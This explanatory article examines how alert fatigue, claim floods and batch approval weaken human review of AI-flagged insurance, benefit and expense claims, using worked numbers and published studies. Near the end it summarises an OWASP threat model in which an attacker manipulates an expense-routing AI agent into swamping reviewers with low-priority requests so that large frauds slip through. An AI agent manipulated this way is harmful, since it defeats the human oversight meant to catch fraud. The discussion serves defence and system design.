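# Alert fatigue and batch approval in human review of AI-flagged financial claims

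## How an AI-flagged claim reaches a human reviewer

Insurers, employers and public bodies receive claims for payment, a small share of which are fraudulent. Few have the staff to examine every claim, so many use software to pick out suspicious ones. A flagged claim is one that a model or a rule has marked as suspicious and sent to a human reviewer, who decides whether to pay it.

Payers rely heavily on this human step to defend their systems. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a fraud model on requests for benefit advances, and its published record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard". The value of this safeguard depends on whether the reviewer examines the claim. Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's response to alerts after many that were false, repeated or unimportant. Batch approval means approving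 many claims with one action, without a separate decision on each. Either can leave human review formally in place after reviewers have stopped examining claims.

### From submission to payment

Suppose a driver sends her insurer a repair bill for $1,200. The insurer's software first checks facts such as whether the policy was in force and whether the same bill has come in before. A fraud model then uses features like the amount, the date and the driver's history to compare the claim with past claims whose outcomes the insurer knows, and produces a fraud score. In the simplest case, the score is a probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a score of 0.10 means that about 10 in 100 claims like this one should turn out to be fraudulent.

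The insurer sets a score threshold in advance. If a claim scores below it, the software pays the claim without anyone seeing it. Otherwise, the claim joins a queue, which in the simplest design is ordered by arrival time. A reviewer eventually opens the claim and decides whether the insurer will pay it.

Many payers add fixed rules to the model, such as one that flags a second claim within thirty days. *Integrating machine learning models with business rule triggers to boost performance* (2025), a health insurance case study, found that the combination identified fraudulent cases substantially better.

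The DWP system is among the better documented ones. People who have just applied for Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP granted 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The model estimates the probability of fraud for each request it scores, and DWP staff review those above the threshold, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the system, says the model scores almost a million requests a year. Review delays honest claimants only slightly. DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the median payment was made one day after application for flagged requests that a reviewer approved, and on the same day for requests that no fraud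 control had picked out.

Life insurance claims involve larger sums and slower checks. *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims* (Malinga, 2026) describes a South African insurer that handles over 9,000 claims a month. Its software uses government records, fraud databases and industry trends to produce alerts, and an assessor decides whether a claim needs further investigation.

Health care billing involves far more claims, and fraudulent bills often look ordinary. *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* (2025) lists the usual forms of fraud in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme: charges for services that nobody provided, codes for a more expensive service than the patient received, and false diagnoses that inflate the bill. An employer's expense system works the same way on a smaller scale. For example, an employee submits a $40 taxi receipt, the software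 flags it because the date falls on a weekend, and someone in the finance department receives the flagged claim.

An insurer's model can flag a claim after it is submitted. Injury and property claims can stay open for months, and the model can score them again as documents arrive. Carrier Management (2025) reports on a study by CLARA Analytics, a vendor of such software, in which a model identified suspicious claims as early as two weeks after the first notice of loss. The model marked 9% of open claims as strong candidates for a special investigation unit, the insurer's team of fraud specialists.

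### What the reviewer sees and can do

A reviewer's screen typically shows the claimant, the amount, the supporting documents and the claimant's earlier claims. The system's designers must also decide whether to show the fraud score. DWP withholds it from the employee who handles a flagged advance, does not tell them that the model made the referral, and mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, but it also prevents reviewers from using the score to decide which claims deserve the most time.

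The reviewer can usually do one of five things.

- Approve the claim, after which the money leaves.
- Refuse it. The claimant may then appeal, and under DWP's rules may also simply ask for another advance.
- Ask for evidence, such as an invoice or proof of identity. The claim leaves the queue for a while and takes up a reviewer's time again when the answer comes.
- Escalate it to someone with more time or expertise. At Discovery Life this can mean a site visit, a check with the treating doctor or a referral to a medical panel.
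- Approve a group of claims together, where the software allows it, by selecting several rows in a list and confirming once.

Approval takes the reviewer less effort than the other actions because it usually closes the case immediately. A refusal needs a reason that will survive an appeal, and a request for evidence creates more work later. Reviewers also get lopsided feedback, since an honest claimant will complain about a refusal but a fraudster won't report a mistaken approval.

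### Why most flagged claims are honest

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and 0.5% of them (the prevalence), or 50, are fraudulent. The model flags 25 of these, along with 225 of the 9,950 honest claims (the false positives). The review queue then holds 250 claims. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 25 divided by 250, or 10%, so a careful reviewer will find that nine in ten flagged claims are honest.

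This is not a bad model. It leaves almost 98% of honest claims alone, and a claim that it flags is twenty times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim drawn at random. Precision is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, so that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud there is to find. In general:

precision = (prevalence × share of fraud caught) ÷ (prevalence × share of fraud caught + (1 − prevalence) × share of honest claims flagged)

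With a prevalence of 5% instead of 0.5%, the same model would reach a precision of about 54%. The effect is familiar in network security. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, call it a fundamental statistical obstacle and cite measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to a real attack. A larger share of the alerts that fraud reviewers see are real, but low prevalence reduces precision in the same way.

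Published figures suggest that a fraud rate of 0.5% is a reasonable assumption for some lines of business and too low for others. Discovery Life puts fraud at under 0.5% of its claims, which at 9,000 claims a month means fewer than 45. *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* gives a figure of under 1% for Medicare. For British benefits, the UK National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) cites an estimate that fraud accounted for £6.5 billion of the £292.2 billion spent in 2024-25, which is about 2.2% of the money, not of the claims.

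All of these figures are less certain than they look. An insurer's own figure presumably leaves out the fraud it never noticed. The British figure comes from a sample of claims that officials check in detail, and DWP's *Background information and methodology note* warns that such estimates "are not a measure of proven fraud". DWP has no such sample for advances. Schofield (2025), its most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no random checking programme for them and so cannot give the exact share that is fraudulent. It can count refusals. Over three years, its staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had rated high-risk, which saved less than £5 million.

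Published figures for precision are even harder to find. The closest large-scale figure comes from Targeted Case Review, a DWP programme in which staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. NAO reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites a similar figure, 21%, from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. About four in five reviews therefore found nothing wrong, and the share with fraud must be lower than 20% because that figure includes honest mistakes by claimants. The article also reports that DWP is now testing a model to choose the cases.

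DWP calculates its advances model's precision, which it calls the "true discovery rate", but publishes only comparisons. Requests that the model flags are 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in a control sample. Precision can't be calculated from that ratio without the control sample's fraud rate. If that rate were 1%, precision would be about 3%, and if it were 10%, precision would be 29%.

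DWP counts a referral as correct if the reviewer refused payment. When a tired reviewer approves a fraudulent advance, DWP therefore records the referral as a false positive, and the model looks worse than it is. The error can also enter the model's training data, because DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. A payer that judges its model by its reviewers' decisions needs some separate check on the reviewers.

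### Moving the threshold

A payer can change these numbers by moving the threshold. Every row of the table uses the same 10,000 daily claims, 50 of them fraudulent. The middle row is the worked case above, and the other two are invented but show the typical pattern.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | False positives | Claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
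| Worked case | 25 | 25 | 225 | 250 | 10% |
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 1,160 | 1,200 | 3.3% |

With each step down the table, the software catches 15 more frauds, but the second step adds far more false positives than the first. The first adds 185, or about 12 for each additional fraud caught, and the second adds 935, or about 62 for each. At some point, catching another fraud no longer justifies the reviewers' time and the delay to honest claimants. Where that point lies depends on the sums at stake. The harm from a high threshold is easy to overlook because the software pays the missed claims automatically, so no reviewer has a chance to stop them.

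Real models show the same tension between catching fraud and avoiding false alarms. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) tested several on car insurance claims. A decision tree, which sorts claims through a series of yes-or-no questions, caught 18% of the fraud, and 17% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. XGBoost, which combines many such trees, caught only 2% of the fraud, but 83% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. These results come from two different models rather than one model at two thresholds, and from the paper's first round of tests, before it corrected for the rarity of fraud in the training data.

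The same experiment shows why accuracy, the share of all claims that a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. XGBoost's accuracy was 94% and the decision tree's was 89%. But the reported rates imply that about 6% of the claims were fraudulent, so a program that never flagged anything would also have scored about 94%. They also imply that in a setting like Discovery Life's, with 0.5% prevalence and the same error rates, the decision tree's precision would drop from 17% to about 1.5%.

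A claim enters the review queue when its score reaches a set threshold. The threshold does not limit the number of claims, so if more of them score above it, the queue grows regardless of how many reviewers are available.

### A team of five reviewers

The insurer in the worked case has five reviewers, who together have 1,800 minutes a day for flagged claims. Their review capacity is the number of claims they can examine properly in a given time. A proper examination takes 6 minutes, so their capacity is 300 claims a day. On a normal day the model flags 250 claims, with an average value of $1,200 and an average fraud score of 0.10, consistent with the model's precision of 10%. Examining them properly takes 1,500 minutes, which leaves 300 minutes to spare.

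One day, 2,000 near-identical claims for $40 each arrive along with the usual 250. They also have a score of 0.10, and the model flags all 2,250. It also flags a fraudulent claim for $48,000, whose score of 0.05 only just reaches the insurer's threshold. The queue now holds 2,251 claims, about seven and a half times what the team can handle in a day. This is a claim flood, a sudden inflow, accidental or deliberate, of far more flagged claims than reviewers can examine.

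The 2,000 small claims total $80,000, and the one large claim is for $48,000, or 60% of that amount. The model's score estimates the likelihood of fraud and does not reflect the amount at stake, so a queue sorted by score alone would put the large claim last.

### Alert fatigue, from the ward to the claims desk

Much of the idea of alert fatigue comes from hospitals. Monitors in intensive care sound so many alarms, a large share of them false, that staff respond late or switch the alarms off. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a research review, aimed to provide a harmonised definition, but this was difficult because many publications described the term only loosely or not at all. The problem also appeared in prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue in that setting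 as a mental state in which alerts use up so much time and energy that clinicians ignore relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones.

Researchers do not agree on what causes alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two explanations that earlier work tended to mix. Under cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have time to sort. Under desensitisation, they respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often. Overload calls for fewer alerts, while changing how alerts look might reduce desensitisation.

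Security teams use the term "alert fatigue" for much the same problem. Ndichu and colleagues attribute it to rules that flag generously, so that they miss few attacks, combined with a limited number of analysts. They propose tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the false positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. On their account, alert fatigue begins when one or more of these exceeds the level a site can tolerate.

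A payer has reason to define alert fatigue by how reviewers respond to alerts rather than how they feel, because a wrongly dismissed alert lets a fraudulent claim through whether or not the reviewer feels weary. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour is a weak stand-in for a subjective state. But many of the 20 junior doctors they interviewed did not feel fatigued when they recognised an alert at a glance and cancelled it, so a definition based on feeling would miss those responses.

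A weaker response to alerts may be correct, and this is the harder problem. Doctors override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to research cited by Ancker and colleagues, and often with good reason. If the flagging system has a precision of 10%, nine in ten flagged claims are legitimate, so a reviewer who approves nine in ten may be deciding correctly. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is still reading the claims.

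Claims review also differs from hospital work because a doctor who dismisses an alert has usually been interrupted in another task, whereas a claims reviewer's task is to review the alerts. Findings from hospitals and security teams are a good source of hypotheses about claims review, but they do not show how large the effect is there.

Batch approval is easier to observe than alert fatigue because the software's records show many claims with the same approver and the same time. It means approving many claims in one action without deciding on each one. A reviewer who judges forty claims one by one and then confirms them together has made forty decisions, so this is not batch approval. Pressing "approve" forty times in a minute without reading is not batch approval either, because each claim gets a separate action, though it may well be alert fatigue.

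## How a flood of small claims hides a large one

On the flood day in the worked case, five reviewers who can properly examine 300 claims receive 2,251, including a fraudulent one for $48,000. That claim can get past them even if none is careless. The reviewers might not open it before a payment deadline (delay), the one who opens it might have less than a minute to examine it (dilution), or someone might approve it as part of a group (grouping). A payer that prevents one of these can easily fail to prevent the others.

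### Utilisation and time per claim

A queue's utilisation is the number of claims that arrive in a period divided by the number that reviewers can properly examine in that time. It is 250 ÷ 300, or 0.83, on the insurer's normal day and 2,251 ÷ 300, or about 7.5, on the flood day. When utilisation stays above 1, either the backlog grows or reviewers spend less time on each claim.

At the normal utilisation of 0.83, the team has room for only 50 more claims a day. If one of the five reviewers is off sick, capacity falls to 240 claims and utilisation rises to 1.04. A flood can also build up slowly. An extra 100 claims a day would add 50 a day to the backlog, so the team would be 1,000 claims behind after four working weeks, even though no single day stood out.

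On the flood day, the team can keep spending six minutes on each claim and take 7.5 working days, or finish the same day by spending 48 seconds on each (1,800 minutes ÷ 2,251 claims). Examining every claim for six minutes on the day it arrives would take 38 reviewers.

The 7.5 days cover only the claims already in the queue. The usual 250 still arrive every day, and the team can handle just 50 more than that. The team ends the first day 1,951 claims behind and needs another 39 working days, or nearly eight weeks, to catch up, so the pressure to hurry lasts much longer than the flood.

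### Delay

If the insurer handles claims in order of arrival and the large claim came last, a reviewer would not open it until the eighth day. Suppose the insurer has promised a decision within five working days, and its software pays any claim still undecided by then. By the end of the fifth day the team has examined 1,500 of the 2,251 claims, and the software pays the other 751 unread. The large claim is certain to be among them if it arrived last, and has a one in three chance if its place in the queue is random. If the software instead holds undecided claims, it pays no claim unread, but hundreds of honest claimants wait for their money.

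*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that pays by default. Pix is Brazil's instant payment system, and its completed transfers are final. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for human review for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer goes through if no analyst has decided by then. A fixed rule sends transfers with high fraud scores to the analysts and automatically blocks those with the highest. The baseline team of six analysts runs at about 80% utilisation, close to the insurer's 83%. Zeimarani and colleagues then cut the team without changing the rule. The smaller teams' utilisation figures in the table are calculated from the baseline.

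| Analysts | Approximate utilisation | Alerts that expired without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 77% |

With the team halved, the share of victims' money that the system stopped before the transfer went through fell from 56.5% to 24.4%.

The simulated expiry rate of 77% is about twice what analysts' capacity alone would predict. At a utilisation of 1.6, they have time for about 62% of alerts, so about 38% should expire. The gap probably arises because analysts take alerts in order of arrival. Once the queue is long, an alert reaches an analyst with little of its 30 minutes left and often expires before the analyst finishes. An insurer with a five-day deadline and six-minute examinations would lose very little work this way, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for a claims desk.

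Shift timing also mattered. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the same analyst hours evenly over the day, instead of matching them to the arrival of transfers, the share of expired alerts rose from 2% to 52%. They also tested a rule that requires a higher score for an alert as the queue gets longer. With three analysts, only 12% of this rule's alerts expired, and it stopped 40.2% of victims' money in time. With six analysts, the fixed rule lost less money (12.1% of the total, against 22.1%), so a payer needs to know its staffing to pick the better rule.

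One of the tests comes closer to a claim flood, which adds claims rather than cutting staff. In that test, five times as much fraud arrived while the team stayed at six. Every rule then stopped only 9% to 16% of victims' money in time, partly because the rules' limits on alerts stayed the same.

The simulation roughly reproduces Brazil's published recovery figures for 2025, but its review times and accuracy are assumptions. An alert takes a median of six minutes to review, and an analyst has a 50% to 85% chance of recognising a fraud, depending on its type. The simulated analysts never hurry, so a longer queue changes how many alerts they reach but not how well they judge them. The results therefore cover delay but not dilution or grouping.

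### Dilution

Reviewers can avoid the delay by working faster. What this costs depends on how quickly their chance of spotting fraud falls as they spend less time on each claim. For illustration, assume that it follows this curve, where *t* is the number of minutes spent on a claim:

detection = 1 − exp(−*t* ÷ 2)

The curve is not a measurement. It starts at zero, and each extra minute adds less than the one before.

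| Time per claim | Claims per day | Chance of catching a fraudulent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 300 | 95% |
| 3 minutes | 600 | 78% |
| 1.5 minutes | 1,200 | 53% |
| 48 seconds | 2,251 | 33% |

For the $48,000 claim, the average loss rises from about $2,400 with a six-minute examination to about $32,000 with one of 48 seconds.

The real drop could be steeper. If a reviewer needs the first 30 seconds to open the documents, 18 seconds remain for judging the claim, and the same curve gives a 14% chance of catching it. The chance at six minutes would hardly change, at 94%. Even with enough time, a reviewer may not look carefully, because repetition and rarity also affect attention.

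Hurrying can still be the right decision if nothing distinguishes one claim from another. Suppose the team picked 300 of the 2,251 claims at random and gave each its full six minutes. A fraudulent claim would have a 13% chance of being picked and a 95% chance of detection if picked, or about a 13% chance of detection overall. If the team spent 48 seconds on every claim instead, the chance of detection would be 33%. The first minute of review adds far more to the chance of detection than the sixth, so a manager who wants to catch as many frauds as possible should tell the team to speed up.

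Giving the $48,000 claim the same 48 seconds as a $40 claim is a mistake. The reviewer could spend six minutes on it by spending about a seventh of a second less on each of the other claims.

### Grouping

A reviewer may also stop judging claims individually. Suppose the software groups claims by the reason for the flag, and the large claim was flagged for the same reason as the 2,000 small ones. The reviewer opens a few, finds that they look alike, and approves all 2,001 with one action. Nobody has judged the large claim individually, even if there was enough time to review each claim.

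Spot checks offer little protection, because a reviewer who opens ten claims at random before approving the group has a 0.5% chance of opening the large one. The group's total of $128,000 is a better clue, since it averages about $64 per claim and almost every claim is for $40. To notice the discrepancy, though, the reviewer would have to see the total and divide it by the number of claims.

### What keeps the large claim hidden

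The large claim stays hidden because the insurer handles claims in order of arrival, has no separate route for large amounts, doesn't show the amount where a reviewer would notice it, and puts no value limit on bulk approval. The table shows what happens if the insurer changes only one of these.

| Change | Delay | Dilution | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the largest amounts first | Prevented | Still possible | Still possible |
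| Show the amount prominently | Still possible | Less likely | Less likely |
| Exclude large claims from bulk approval | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Prevented |
| Give large claims their own reviewers | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

If the largest amounts come first, a reviewer reaches the $48,000 claim on the first morning. But if the team has a target of 48 seconds per claim, the reviewer still spends only 48 seconds on it, and a reviewer who approves the whole list at once still approves that claim too.

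Suppose the software limits bulk approval to claims of $1,000 or less. If reviewers approve the 2,000 small claims in bulk, they have time that day to spend six minutes on each of the other 251. The large claim gets a proper examination, but the insurer has paid out $80,000 on claims that nobody read. If reviewers examine the small claims one by one instead, the large claim is back in a queue of 2,251, where it may wait until the eighth day or get 48 seconds of review.

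Assigning separate reviewers to large claims prevents all three failures, as long as those reviewers stay on large claims. A manager who moves them to the main queue during a flood removes the protection when the insurer needs it. Claims slightly below a fixed cutoff also stay in the main queue, and a flood of large claims would overload the separate team in the same way.

### Accidental floods, mass fraud and decoys

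The same long queue can have different causes. The most common is a badly set threshold. With the lower threshold described earlier, the insurer's model flags 1,200 of its 10,000 daily claims instead of 250. Utilisation rises to 4, and reviewers have a minute and a half for each claim. The model now flags 40 frauds a day rather than 25, but on the assumed curve the reviewers catch only about 21, down from about 24 at the original threshold. They also have to review nearly a thousand more honest claims a day.

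A flood of this kind is fairly easy to recognise, because the number of flagged claims jumps while the number of submitted claims stays the same. When outside events cause the jump, submissions rise too. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* describes surges in fraudulent claims for televisions and electronics that often coincide with major sporting tournaments and product launches. Many separate customers can cause such a surge without any trying to overwhelm the reviewers.

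In mass fraud, the money is stolen through the small claims. If all 2,000 of the $40 claims are fraudulent, they cost the insurer $80,000, well over the value of the large one. A team that finds the large claim and approves the rest protects the smaller sum. A fraud score of 0.10 on each small claim implies about 200 frauds worth $8,000, but if one person submitted all of them, the loss may be either nothing or the full $80,000.

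*AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice charged 324 defendants in June 2025 over health care fraud schemes with more than $14.6 billion in intended losses. Prosecutors accuse two of them, executives of marketing companies in Pakistan, of using AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products, and of selling the recordings with stolen patient data to support about $703 million in fraudulent claims. These figures are the value of the claims, not their number, so they don't show how much the fraud lengthened any review queue. Still, sums this large are a reason for payers not to treat repeated claims as harmless.

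Decoys are small claims meant to keep reviewers busy while a large one goes through. The sender loses little if the insurer refuses all the decoys. Before anyone examines the claims, a decoy flood can look identical to a mass fraud.

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, covers the risks of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In one of its examples, an agent reads employees' expense claims and routes them for payment. An attacker manipulates the agent into sending human reviewers thousands of low-priority requests, and the reviewers start approving high-impact fraudulent ones without proper scrutiny. The example comes from a threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, and not from a reported incident. The guide does not estimate how often such an attack occurs or how likely it is to succeed.

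Unlike in the worked case, the extra requests in this scenario come from the payer's own software, so the number of submitted claims need not rise. To someone watching the totals, the attack could look like a badly set threshold. A payer that sees a jump in flagged claims should therefore check whether somebody has interfered with the software before adjusting the settings.

OWASP also considers an attack in which repetition affects the software instead of the reviewer. The agent at first flags a series of similar fraudulent expenses but gradually starts treating them as normal. Hasty approvals during a flood of claims could have a similar effect without any attack on the software, if the payer trains its model on reviewers' decisions.

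There is some evidence that fraudsters study how payers work. Scott Clayton, head of claims fraud at the insurer Zurich UK, warned that they are becoming more knowledgeable about the claims process (McGee, 2026, *Zurich warns fraudsters are getting better at exploiting 'weak' spots*). That knowledge would help someone plan a decoy flood, but it would also help with most other kinds of fraud, so the warning is weak evidence that fraudsters use decoys.

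### AI and the volume of claims

AI has made false evidence easier to produce. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that employers reimburse expenses from pictures of receipts and insurers pay for damage from photographs, and that image models can now fabricate both realistically. Once a fraudster has a convincing template, forging another receipt takes very little work. Fraudsters could use these tools to file a flood of small claims, or just as easily to forge better evidence for a few large ones.

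So far, British figures fit the second pattern better. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reports that an analysis by Zurich UK and the analytics company Quantexa found AI-made supporting evidence in one in five fake claims. Zurich detected 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million in the year to September 2026 (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*). If the one in five applies to all of these, Zurich found between two and three claims a day with AI-made evidence. The average detected fraud was worth about £25,000, far more than a $40 claim.

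Growth has also been modest. In an earlier annual count, Zurich recorded 4,049 claims worth £94.79 million. By the later count, the number had risen by about 8% and the value by about 15%.

Across the industry, the number of fraudulent claims detected fell in 2025. LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’* reports that members of the Association of British Insurers detected 93,900, 2.7% fewer than the year before, while the total value rose by 14% to £1.34 billion. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports that Aviva, another large insurer, identified over 18,400 suspect claims that year. Aviva says that AI-generated images and manipulated documents support a growing number of them. Its total was a record, but it included the newly acquired Direct Line brands for the first time, so it isn't evidence of a surge.

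Travel insurance is the exception. The number of detected frauds rose by 85% in a year to 4,500, but their total value rose by only 16%, so the average fell from roughly £3,000 to £1,900. The start of a flood of small claims would look like this, although the published figures don't show whether AI contributed.

All of these counts are limited as evidence about floods because they include only fraud that insurers detected. They miss fraudulent claims that slipped through an overloaded queue, and a successful flood could even lower the number of detected frauds. They also leave out honest claims that the software flagged, which make up most of a typical reviewer's work.

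Automated calls can take up staff time before anyone submits a claim. Recamara quotes an executive of Pindrop, which sells voice authentication to health insurers, as saying that customers had received 15,000 bot calls in a couple of months. That is about 250 a day. Pindrop benefits from making the problem sound serious, and bot calls are not flagged claims, but the same insurance staff often have to handle both.

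Even growth on the scale of the travel figures would overload the team in the worked case. If its flagged claims rose by 85%, from 250 to about 460 a day, utilisation would rise from 0.83 to 1.54. The reviewers would either have just under four minutes for each claim or fall another 160 claims behind every day.

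## Why reviewers miss rare fraud among repeated alerts

Even on a normal day, when the insurer's five reviewers can spend six minutes on each flagged claim, they will approve some fraudulent ones. Sometimes the documents show no sign of fraud. At other times a reviewer notices something odd but approves the claim because most slightly odd claims have turned out to be honest. Better documents and training help reviewers who can't see the signs of fraud, but do much less for a reviewer who sees them and wants stronger evidence.

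### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures these two problems separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a reviewer can tell fraudulent claims from honest ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling a claim fraudulent.

Suppose a reviewer reads each claim and forms an impression of how suspicious it is. On a scale of suspicion, honest claims average 0 and fraudulent claims average 3, and both groups vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′, and here it is 3. The groups overlap slightly because a few honest claims look odd and a few fraudulent ones look clean. The reviewer therefore has to choose how suspicious a claim must look before refusing it.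 The table shows three such choices applied to the insurer's normal queue of 25 fraudulent and 225 honest claims.

| Suspicion needed to refuse | Fraud missed | Honest claims refused | Frauds caught (of 25) | Honest claimants refused (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 5% | 9% | 24 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 16% | 2% | 21 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 17 | 1 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, but the strictest criterion lets through six times as much fraud as the loosest. It also makes the reviewer look better, because about 96% of all decisions are correct, compared with 92% under the loosest, and only one honest claimant a day has reason to complain instead of twenty.

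A payer that knows the right answers for a set of claims can calculate both quantities from the reviewer's decisions:

d′ = z(share of fraud caught) − z(share of honest claims refused)

c = −½ × [z(share of fraud caught) + z(share of honest claims refused)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, and c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving. The three rows give c = −0.15, 0.5 and 1.0, all with d′ = 3.

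Wanting more evidence when fraud is rare is partly rational. On the same scale, the criterion with the lowest average cost is:

best criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × cost of stopping an honest claim ÷ cost of paying a fraudulent one]

where *p* is the probability of fraud before the reviewer opens the claim. If both errors cost the same, the ideal reviewer misses 7% of fraud when half the claims are fraudulent, 22% when a tenth are, and 51% when one in a hundred is.

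The costs of the two errors vary by claim, though. Suppose that stopping an honest claim for further checks costs the insurer $50. The best criterion is then about 2.3 for a $40 claim with a fraud score of 0.10, and about 0.2 for the $48,000 claim with its score of 0.05. The reviewer should therefore stop the large claim on slight doubt, even though this would mean stopping about 42% of similar honest claims. If the large claim is fraudulent, a reviewer who has spent the day on $40 claims and applies the same criterion to it has a 24% chance of missing the fraud, compared with about 0.3% using the best criterion.

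### Rarity

In visual search experiments, people's criteria for reporting a target shift considerably when targets become rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

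Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* whether people failed to see the rare tools or saw them but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures each, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
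|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could change their answers corrected most of their misses of rare tools, so they must have noticed those tools a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct their answers. This goes further than their data, since misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real increase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes later experiments in which Wolfe and other researchers forced people to answer more slowly, which did not help them find more rare targets.

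The result still matters for claims because approval is the most common action and the easiest. If the money leaves as soon as a reviewer approves a claim, the reviewer can't act on second thoughts a moment later. Holding approved payments for an hour would let reviewers reverse an approval, serving the same purpose as the correction key.

Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture, while a claims reviewer may take six minutes per claim. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. A later study of breast cancer screening did find an effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested mammogram readers in their clinical work, where cancer is rare,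 and in a setting where it was common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the other setting, according to a summary of the study titled *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The researchers chose the cases, so the 30% does not measure the hospital's usual performance, but the comparison is informative because the images were the same.

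Unlike some other medical studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when lesions are rare, even among novices. It suggests that the task may have been too easy to show one. If the task was too easy, rarity increases misses most in claims where the evidence of fraud is ambiguous.

The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 papers. Each comparison tested how people searched when targets appeared in about half of the trials and when they appeared in at most 30%. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer "no target". This shift in their criterion was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably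 smaller for professionals than for novices, so a payer should not count on experience to prevent it.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies in the meta-analysis tended to report the largest effects. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

The shift should be smaller still for the insurer, because 10% of its flagged claims are fraudulent, whereas targets appeared in only 2% to 5% of trials in most of the low-prevalence conditions. The trend across the studies implies a shift about 0.4 standard deviations smaller at 10% than at 2%. A reviewer's attention depends on the fraud rate among flagged claims, not the much lower rate among all claims.

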